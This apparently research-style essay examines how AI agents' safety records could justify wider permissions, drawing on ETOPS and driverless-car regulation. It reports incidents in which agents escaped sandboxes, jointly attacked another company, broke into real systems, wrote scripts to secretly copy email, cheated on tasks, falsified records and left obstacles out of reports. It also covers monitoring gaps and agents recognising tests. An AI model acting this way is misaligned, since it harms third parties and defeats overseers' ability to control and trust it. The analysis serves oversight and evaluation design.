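These near misses may also have helped cause later ones. OpenAI's research model was in training while agents had the unintended message board and internet access. The company later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had rewarded it in at least one case. A harmful action that goes unnoticed during training can therefore become more common, whereas the same action in a finished product doesn't change the model.

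The breach also shows how much the participation rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack, but among the 1,200 or so that used the message board, the share was about 58%. The second figure better reflects how likely agents are to join when they have the opportunity, because those agents had it. But their decisions were not independent, since agents recruited and assigned work to one another. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

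OpenAI's customers use its models with more safeguards than the agents in the incident had. In a test OpenAI built after the breach, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. Both results are reassuring about the products, but they also mean that a clean product record depends heavily on the safeguards. If an agent would attack in 20% of sessions without them and 0.2% with them, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing no attacks in 100 sessions with them.

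### Tests left online by mistake

Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported incidents in which the main change was that agents gained network access. In each case, the agents were taking part in hacking tests that should have been offline, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies in May 2026. A Meta model changed another company's internal systems.

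Hindustan Times summarises four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping.

The fourth case was the earliest, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable, so it couldn't complete the task. It tried to stop, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into another organisation's machine, gained administrator access and kept collecting passwords until its budget ran out. If it had been able to stop, the run would have ended harmlessly and looked like evidence of good judgement. To learn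 what such an agent does when it can't stop or get help, a tester would have to remove those options deliberately.

Anthropic missed this case in its first search for incidents. It used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, but they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Between January and August, nobody knew that this harm had occurred, so any judgement about the model's past conduct rested on an incomplete record.

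The first search found three cases, or about 1 in 47,000 transcripts. That rate includes transcripts from properly sealed tests, which should not count because the agents had no opportunity to attack a real company. If only 400 runs had been online, four incidents would be a rate of 1%.

### Personal agents and permission settings

Reduced review led to the unwanted keyboard sale by Meta's Muse, after its user, Matt Robb, chose "Always" in a permission prompt. According to Mint, Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the prompt clearer. Muse may have followed its setting exactly, and Robb may have misunderstood what the setting allowed. If an agent asks before every sale because its settings require it, the user learns little about whether it would ask when it should without that requirement.

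Later reports about personal agents show why assessors should count attempts as well as harm. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes two agents built on xAI's Grok Bot that tried 31 times in five days to open apps on company accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any company data, so a record of successful intrusions would be clean. (The figures come from NewCore, which sells security for agents and therefore has an interest in the problem.)

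The same article repeats Reuters' account of more than two dozen internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by Muse. One employee found that the agent had read a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee did not recall giving it access. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed several concerning actions to hallucinations, or false statements by the model. Investigators need logs of what the agent did, because its own account could include a harmful action that never happened or omit one that did.

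### A harmful action unrelated to the task

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a failure that is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a job. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that it happened in a training run on 17 October. An agent was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, its software replaced the session history with a summary, which is common when a long run fills the space available to the model. The summary was accurate, but the agent then began a different task, writing scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

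The agent checked its original instructions and saw that they had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It never ran the scripts. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case, and the company found eight similar ones in the same training run.

This failure followed a reset of the agent's working memory, with no widening of its permissions just beforehand. Such resets happen mainly in long runs, so a pilot of ten-minute sessions might include none, however many users it had. A count of opportunities also suits this failure poorly, because secretly copying email would not have helped the agent write about fitness. The number of resets is a better denominator for failures like this. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 independent resets without such a failure to show that fewer than 1% lead to one.

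OpenAI suspects that the behaviour is linked to training meant to help models resist prompt injection. It removed one set of training data, but those data cannot be the only cause, because similar behaviour had also appeared in models that were not trained on them. If the suspicion is right, training against prompt injection contributed to a different danger. A developer who adds defences while widening permissions should therefore not assume that the new agent is at least as safe as the old one in every respect.

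### Whether near misses gave warning

OpenAI's monitoring record from March had about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. OpenAI published it before the summer's incidents, so it is a useful test of whether small faults predict large ones.

| Later incident | What had changed | Earlier sign | What the sign did not indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model leaves its sandbox | Model and running time | Coding agents worked around restrictions | An hour of attempts could succeed |
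| Agents attack Hugging Face | Model, safeguards and contact between agents | The same, then break-ins from May | Hundreds of agents would act together against another company |
| Claude models enter real systems | Network access | The January case, unnoticed until August | How many other runs were online |
| Muse agrees to a sale | Review | None known | The user misunderstood the setting |
| Agent writes scripts to copy email | Memory reset in a long run | Other faults involving resets | An accurate summary would not prevent it |

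In the first two rows, the March record was a fairly good guide to the kind of failure that followed. OpenAI had found agents that got around restrictions to finish their tasks, and agents did the same in July. METR's incident database, published in May, was a further warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) classed about 25 of the database's 44 incidents as deceptive. Two months later, agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale.

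The March record gave little indication of scale, partly because the failure rate among agents working separately does not show what happens when they share discoveries. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work separately, an average of 1.2 agents will get access. There is about a 70% chance that at least one agent finds a way, and if agents share every discovery, all 1,200 will then have it. Sharing therefore raises the average to about 840, even though no agent has become more capable or more inclined to break rules.

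Hindsight exaggerates the match between small and large failures, because an investigator with 1,000 alerts to choose from can probably find one that resembles almost any later incident. The November case also counts against relying on the March record, in which OpenAI had found no motives beyond the task. Developers could properly test whether small failures predict large ones by recording in advance which serious failures they expect from their near misses, then checking how many of those occur and how many others they failed to predict.

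METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators can't determine this from the incident alone, but researchers can recreate it and vary the conditions.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated publicly reported incidents in offline copies with fake data. For each incident, the researchers built one version with the reported cause and one without it, and a program checked whether harm had occurred. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金* reports that they reproduced the original harm in 96 of 108 tests. Some of these needed older or weaker models, or adjustments to the set-up. Among five leading current models, the highest recurrence rate was about 30%.

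In the 62 cases without an attacker, agents had overlooked ordinary traps, such as a test program that shared a database with the live product, or a payment in the wrong unit. Most of the harm still occurred when the user's instructions repeated a rule like "do not change this". In the UK institute's simulation, by contrast, clearer instructions sharply reduced attacks. The likely reason for the difference is that an agent can obey a rule only if it realises that an action would break the rule. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete it while believing that it is following instructions.

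These replications support using near misses to choose what to test before widening permissions. To judge how large a failure could be, a developer also has to consider what the agent could reach if the restriction failed and how many other agents could use the same route.

### What incident counts leave out

Few published incident reports include the number of runs in which the same thing could have happened. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March, Hindustan Times reports. If people used agents twice as much in the later period, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Better reporting could also have raised the count without any change in the agents.

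According to METR's risk report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person at least eight hours involved cheating. This figure covers only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents cheated across all runs. For example, if an agent completed 42 of 100 tasks honestly and 8 by cheating, 16% of its successes would involve cheating, but only 8% of all its runs would be successes achieved that way. Still, the figure suggests that developers should check how an agent succeeded on long tasks before they treat its success as a reason to trust it.

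Companies also choose much of what becomes public. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), OpenAI released six incident reports in September under a new disclosure framework. It had published more than two dozen by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. The total depends on what counts as losing control. If the allegations are accurate, the public record contained about a third of the cases, and these were probably not a random sample.

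Outside investigators have seen more, but under restrictions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not confirm the company's separate report, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions. A LessWrong reader argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes.

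OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If OpenAI could not detect that reasoning, finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that none occurred.

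Most of the serious incidents occurred in tests or training, not in products. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, though they overstated the misbehaviour.

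The models keep changing too. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI's November models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to users. A company that learned about near misses mainly from its agents' reports might therefore see fewer after an upgrade, even if just as many occurred.

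### How banks responded

Several large and mid-sized American banks tightened their agents' permissions after the OpenAI incidents. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November and based on unnamed sources, no bank had suffered such an incident. The banks still set up teams to check their systems for similar weaknesses.

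They now limit how long agents can work and which systems and credentials agents can use, and they keep agents away from critical systems. Some are reviewing ways to disconnect an agent quickly and testing whether essential work such as fraud detection could continue without it. These limits address several conditions that changed before the summer's incidents, especially running time and access.

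The banks did not treat their own lack of incidents as sufficient evidence of safety. This was reasonable if their agents had seldom faced an impossible task while having a route to systems they were not supposed to use. One source told Reuters that the breach had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models, which could be an overreaction because the OpenAI agents were working without the usual product safeguards. A bank could test whether it was being too cautious by giving its agents similar opportunities in an isolated copy of its systems, with its normal safeguards on.

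Banks are storing activity records where their agents cannot alter them. According to one source, institutions need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. If they also log blocked attempts and the times an agent complied with a restriction, they will have the totals needed to calculate how often agents try to exceed their permissions. Most public incident reports lack these totals.

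## Rules for turning a restricted record into wider permission

Aviation regulators have used totals of this kind for decades to decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest airport. They state what they count, how much they need and when they will withdraw the permission, so their rules are a useful standard for judging the schemes researchers now propose for AI agents.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

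If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. Since 1953, American rules have normally kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their one-engine flying speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls flights beyond this limit extended operations, or ETOPS. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes more widely in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

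The main evidence is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets a maximum shutdown rate for each step. The rate is a 12-month average across every aircraft in the world with the same airframe and engine. Under the usual method, that fleet also needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service.

| Longest permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
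|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

A fleet that meets only the 120-minute standard can still get that approval if the manufacturer lists repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02. After a year of 120-minute flights, it can apply for 180-minute approval. Airlines have to qualify too. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) normally calls for a year's experience with the aircraft before 120-minute flights, and a year of 120-minute flights before 180-minute ones.

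A record at one step supports permission for the next mainly because the FAA counts the same event, an engine shutdown, at every step. An engine stops for much the same reasons whether the nearest airport is 50 minutes away or 170. A shutdown is more dangerous when the diversion is longer, so the FAA requires a lower shutdown rate for longer diversions. Suppose the two engines fail independently, at exactly the permitted rate, and always at the farthest permitted point. At the 120-minute step, one of them stops about once in 10,000 flight hours, and the other then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during the two-hour diversion. The aircraft would lose both engines about once in 100 million flight hours. At the 180-minute step, the same calculation gives about once in 420 million hours, so the lower shutdown rate more than makes up for the extra hour.

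Single shutdowns are also common enough to measure. An engine with a true shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, so it would rarely appear to meet the 180-minute standard. Measuring the rate of double failures directly would take far longer. By the rule of three, showing that they happen less than once in 100 million flight hours would take 300 million flight hours without one, while 250,000 engine-hours on twin-engine aircraft is only 125,000 flight hours.

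The engine record provides no evidence about hazards that arise only during a long diversion. A cargo-hold fire suppression system may work perfectly on short flights but run out too soon on a long one. For such hazards, the FAA requires the manufacturer to show separately how long each time-limited system lasts, and to fly a test diversion with one engine off and the worst failures that could occur in service. The FAA says its decisions to allow longer routes were "never limited to engine reliability alone".

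Manufacturers also have to report lesser events, such as an engine that kept running but did not give the thrust the pilot wanted. They look for the cause of each one and, in most cases, a repair that prevents it from recurring. The fleet's rate has to stay low after approval. A 120-minute fleet has to hold its rate at 0.02 once every airline has made the required repairs, according to the rule as reproduced by ARSA (2024), an American trade association for aircraft repair firms. If a fleet exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

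Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The rules probably contributed to this, but engines were also improving for other reasons.

With the Boeing 777, the FAA began to accept a programme of design work and testing in place of service experience. The manufacturer has to fly diversions of the maximum length, and failures during the test flights must be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect of aircraft it has already approved. Under a third method, the manufacturer combines most of that programme with just 15,000 engine-hours of service. A developer similarly substitutes testing for a service record when it runs an agent through many deliberate attacks before removing approval prompts.

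The comparison with agents has limits. An engine cannot detect how far it is from an airport, but an agent can often tell whether anyone is reviewing its work. People may also try to trick an agent into misbehaving, whereas nobody tries to trick an engine into stopping. The closest equivalent to an engine shutdown is an agent's attempt at an unauthorised action, which is more common than serious harm and can occur both before and after review ends. Attempts during a supervised pilot are useful evidence about unsupervised work only if the agent behaves the same way without supervision.

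### From safety drivers to empty seats

Developers of driverless cars first tested them with a safety driver who could take over, and later removed the driver. Removing the driver is a bigger change than allowing a longer diversion, because the supervised record describes the car and the driver together. When the driver takes over, some situations end immediately, so the record doesn't show what the car would have done alone.

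In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

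The most dangerous decision in this crash was what to do after the impact. A safety driver who had just seen a person go under the car would almost certainly have kept it still. Millions of supervised miles could therefore contain hardly any cases where a car had to make that decision alone. The same applies when a car stops because its software can't handle a situation. A safety driver drives it away, but an empty car may block the road until someone reaches it. Cruise could have looked for such gaps by examining what safety drivers did after taking over and testing whether the car would have done the same.

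Waymo kept its permission. By early 2026 it offered public rides in 10 American cities and planned to open in London, according to Liu and colleagues. Waymo's own published comparisons show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. These comparisons use miles driven without a human driver, so they don't rely on the assumption that supervised results carry over. They are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths, because deaths are far rarer.

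California gave Cruise and Waymo the same permission on the same day, so the commission's evidence did not distinguish Cruise, which soon lost its permit, from Waymo, which kept its own. A single crash and a dispute about disclosure cannot show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous per mile. But the case does suggest that regulators should ask for evidence of how the car behaves at the moments when a safety driver used to step in.

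Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so rare hazards are only part of the problem. (Most driving also takes place in ordinary conditions, so this doesn't mean that those conditions are more dangerous per mile.) Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body run two tests. One resembles a human driving test, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The other places the car in simulated traffic and makes dangerous events much more common than they are on the road, then corrects for this in the result. If the test makes a certain kind of cut-in 100 times as common, each crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. Testers can then estimate the ordinary crash rate without driving billions of miles, if the simulated traffic is realistic. A developer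 could use the same correction for an agent that meets harmful options far more often in a test than it would in normal use.

### Promotion for one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) has the most explicit promotion rule of the schemes for AI agents. Its scheme gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so an agent that has earned permission to answer routine enquiries alone may still need approval to issue refunds. The agent starts by watching people work. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews, later proposes outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring.

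Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a fixed batch that a person had to correct. After the watching stage, a skill moves up a level when

ρ now < ρ three batches earlier, and ρ now ≤ a chosen limit

and a person authorises the change. If the organisation has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must also score well on it. The agent cannot promote itself. Demotion needs no human decision and happens automatically when the correction rate rises too far, or when the work looks too different from what the agent has handled before.

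The formula, if read literally, would never promote a flawless agent, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall. It could also promote an unreliable agent, which is more dangerous. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are bad throughout. If its reviewer catches 17% of them at first and 5% later, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands, the correction rate falls from 1.7% to 0.5%. With a limit of 1%, the agent would qualify for promotion because its reviewer was paying less attention.

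Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planting known errors to check that reviewers still find them. In the example, if a reviewer found only 5 of 100 planted errors, a correction rate of 0.5% would probably mean an error rate of about 10%. The promotion formula would be stronger if it used this estimated error rate.

Their small trial used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of producing answers restored it. This shows that the system can detect and correct a drop in its own measure of quality. The trial did not test promotion, so it does not show that agents the system promotes would cause less harm than agents promoted under another rule.

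### Certificates for a fixed agent

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would leave the decision to an independent body. A developer would give that body a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and, if the results supported the argument, issue a certificate for that agent in a particular environment. Other developers could read the certificate before letting their own agents work with the certified one.

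A certificate of this kind mainly shows how much the agent involves its user. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring this by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that needs only a few approvals gets a higher autonomy level than one that needs constant advice. This measure could reward the wrong agent, because one that finished a task by using a password it had no right to use would appear more autonomous than one that stopped to ask.

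Under the proposal's strictest rule, a new model, tool or environment can void the certificate, and the developer then has to apply again, though a minor update could go through faster. This would prevent a developer from using evidence about reading bank balances to justify letting an agent make payments. It would also be expensive for products that change every few weeks, and developers would have a strong incentive to call their updates minor.

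### Evidence that the work is finished

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose levels for coding agents based on whether anyone can verify what the agent did. They first examined 45 sessions between one developer and a coding agent from April to October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of 322 tasks that the agent edited code for and then marked as complete, 186 (57.8%) had no check in between.

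Under the proposed scheme, an agent may hand back work without approval for each step once it verifies every claim or flags it as unverified, keeps unchecked work below a target, and leaks no passwords or similar secrets into its records. Before several agents may build on each other's work, at least 95% of completed claims must be backed by a check, compared with 42.2% in the sample. An agent that merges and releases code unattended would need proof from independent tests, and would automatically lose the permission if its results got worse. Each permission applies to one class of task, and a new model that leaves more work unchecked is moved back to tighter permissions.

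Many clean records are weak evidence because nobody checked whether the work succeeded, and these gates address that. But the prototype detects only whether a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. Khan and Kumar list this as something they need to fix. Checked work can also be harmful. For example, an agent could delete another team's files, run every test successfully and improve its score. The gates would therefore help a developer decide whether an agent finishes its tasks, but the developer would also need a separate count of unauthorised actions to support wider access.

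### Evidence that no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the agent's present situation. If prices start to swing violently, an earlier test of a trading agent in calm markets is still accurate, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone, even though the agent has not changed.

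Shajari's system attaches conditions to each piece of evidence and monitors for changes that might breach them. When a change breaches a condition, the system identifies the permissions that depended on that evidence and reduces them if the organisation's policy requires it, for example by lowering the trading limit or requiring human approval. New evidence can restore or widen the permissions, but never beyond a ceiling the owner has set.

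Each set of permissions has a version number, so that an approval can't be used once the evidence for it is out of date. If an agent gets approval for a trade under version 41 and the system lowers the agent's limit before the trade goes through, the current version becomes 42. The checkpoint in front of the broker then rejects the trade, and the agent has to apply again.

This design also covers agents that change without a new release, such as those that rewrite their own instructions, build up memories or learn new skills as they work. Under Shajari's system, permissions earned before such a change do not automatically carry over. This improves on schemes that check only the model's name, but it depends on someone noticing the change and writing down the right conditions.

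Shajari showed in simulated trading scenarios that the system could reduce and restore permissions and reject outdated approvals. The tests did not measure whether it prevents harm. The organisation's policy determines how much evidence each permission requires, so if that policy is lax, the system could reliably enforce a bad decision.

### Company and government guidance

Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rely less on an agent's record and set its permissions according to capability and risk. If even the lowest level of autonomy is too risky, the agent needs a redesign. The organisation can raise or lower the level later without reassessing what the agent can do. This approach gives reviewers a reason to refuse a capable agent wide permissions, but it sets no numerical threshold at which a good record should change that decision.

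Governments had also begun to address the problem by 2026, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents. Weber and Taneja describe such frameworks as high-level, and similarly complain that scales of autonomy set out levels without specifying how an agent moves between them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper that, in Shajari's account, treats changing permissions for agents as an emerging problem for standards. Developers who want to widen permissions in steps still have to choose most of the thresholds themselves.

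The schemes compare with ETOPS as follows.

| Scheme | What it counts | Can evidence for one permission support another? | What happens after a change of model? | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS | Engine shutdowns per engine-hour | Partly, with separate tests for new hazards | A new airframe and engine combination needs its own approval | Decades of use |
| Digital Apprentice | Corrected outputs, not opportunities for harm | Between levels of one skill, but not between skills | It rejects updates that lower quality, but the formula has no reset | Quality of answers only |
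| Autonomy certificates | Human involvement, not opportunities for harm | No, a new tool or environment requires renewal | The developer has to renew | None |
| Soei | Checked work, not opportunities for harm | Only within a class of task | Results decide whether the agent keeps its level | Records of one developer's work, but not the gates |
| Continuous authorization | Whatever evidence the organisation supplies | Only if the conditions on the evidence allow it | The system reviews the evidence affected | Simulated trading |

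None of the four schemes for agents requires a count of how often the agent could have done harm and did not. A developer could add this count to any of them. It would fit most easily into the Digital Apprentice, which already separates skills and includes a plan to plant errors, or into Shajari's system, as one of the kinds of evidence that a policy requires.

### Designing an informative pilot

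Suppose a shopping agent asks its user to approve every purchase, and its developer wants to let it spend up to $50 per purchase without approval. A pilot that switched off the prompts for 1,000 users and waited for complaints would probably look successful, because situations that tempt the agent to make an unauthorised purchase are rare and users overlook many bad purchases. A more informative pilot has to produce enough of these situations and record what the agent does.

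The developer should change only the approval rule. The agent keeps its existing shops, payment method and $50 limit, so it will now make the same kind of purchases it used to propose. If the developer also added new shops and a $500 limit, a rise in bad purchases could come from the shops, the limit or the new approval rule. A success would be just as hard to interpret, since better shops could hide worse judgement.

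The model, its instructions, its tools and its memory settings should stay fixed during the pilot. If a security problem forces an update, the developer should treat the updated agent as a new one and restart the count. This need not take long, because the new agent can face the same prepared situations in a few days. But if the developer used those situations in training, the agent may have learned to pass that particular test, and the developer needs new ones.

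It makes sense to begin with reversible actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email to someone outside the company, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. A purchase is closer to reversible if the shop gives full refunds. The developer could restrict the pilot to such shops and still learn whether the agent respects its user's wishes.

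#### Planting opportunities

The developer next decides what counts as misuse. For this agent, it could be any attempt to buy something that the user has ruled out, or that a reasonable user would clearly not have authorised. The prepared situations should make such a purchase useful for the task. For instance, the user wants running shoes by Friday but has told the agent to avoid the only seller that can deliver in time. In another case, the cheapest offer starts a monthly subscription. The developer controls these offers, so an attempted purchase does not go through and the user is not charged. Users should agree to such tests when they join, but should not be told which offers are part of them.

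Planting opportunities saves a lot of time. If a real opportunity arises once in every 1,000 purchases, the developer would need about 300,000 purchases to collect 300. Planting one in every 100 purchases would reduce that to 30,000.

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the agent's propensity is below 1%. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 independent opportunities without a misuse (the exact number is 299). Even an agent that misuses only 1 opportunity in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing this test, because a single misuse is enough to fail. The developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one or two misuses.

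| Misuses allowed | Opportunities needed | Chance of passing with a true propensity of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

All three tests give an agent with a propensity of 1% at most a 5% chance of passing. The second may be the best choice here, since it rejects far fewer good agents for moderate extra work.

The opportunities also have to differ from one another, since 60 situations used five times each may give a bound of only about 5%. If the record contains 100 clean opportunities each for forbidden sellers, hidden subscriptions and unsuitable substitutes, the 1% bound applies to an equal mixture of the three. The bound for any single kind of temptation is weaker, at 3%, so the developer should not rely on the 1% figure if subscriptions are the most common temptation in real use.

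Some planted opportunities will fail as tests because the agent recognises them. If it mentions a possible test in about 10% of cases, the developer could exclude those and prepare 333 situations to end up with about 300. The agent may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the developer can compare how often it misuses planted opportunities with how often it misuses real ones in the logs. If the agent misused 3 of 50 real opportunities and none of 300 planted ones, the planted ones would be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

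#### Recording what the agent would have done

Before removing any prompts, the developer can log each purchase the agent proposes, along with the user's request, the offers the agent saw and the user's decision. Such logs are sensitive. Khan and Kumar found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Their system stores no messages or commands, which avoids the problem but would leave an assessor unable to tell whether a refused purchase was harmful. For a pilot, a better compromise would be to remove the secrets and keep the rest for a limited time.

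The log cannot show how an agent behaves when it knows that nobody will review its proposal. To find out, the developer could randomly select some purchases under $10 and let the agent complete them without review. If the agent attempts unauthorised purchases equally often with and without review, the supervised log is a reasonable guide to unsupervised work. A difference would be a reason to stop, even if the total harm was tiny.

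Blocked attempts at misuse have to count as failures. If an agent attempts to misuse 5% of its opportunities and an automatic check stops 89% of those attempts, it has a 19% chance of causing no harm over 300 opportunities, but only about a 1 in 5 million chance of making no attempts. The attempt rate is better evidence about the agent, though the harm rate is also useful if the developer plans to keep the check after the pilot.

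#### Deciding before the results arrive

The developer should write down the definition of misuse, the number of opportunities and the passing score before the pilot starts. Otherwise the developer can easily blame a failure on a badly designed opportunity, or start again after an unlucky result. An agent with a 1% chance of misuse at each opportunity has about a 5% chance of passing the test that allows no misuses. If the developer restarts the count after each failure without improving the agent, that agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Someone outside the product team could keep the plan and judge disputed cases, as an outside body would for Feng and colleagues' certificates.

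The right threshold depends on what a misuse would cost. If the agent will make a million purchases a month and 1 in 1,000 offers an opportunity for misuse, a propensity of 1% means about 10 unauthorised purchases a month. At $50 each, they would cost $500, which the developer could easily refund. If the opportunities were for unauthorised bank transfers of $50,000 instead, the same propensity would cost $500,000 a month. A developer might then require evidence that the propensity is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 opportunities with no misuse, or keep human approval for transfers.

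The plan should also say when the agent loses the permission. After release, the developer can continue planting opportunities and restore the prompts if the agent misuses two of the first 100. An agent with a 0.1% chance of misusing each opportunity would trigger this rule less than 1% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would trigger it about 96% of the time. As with ETOPS, the developer would count the same event before and after widening the permission, and could notice a change in behaviour long before enough customers complained to reveal it.
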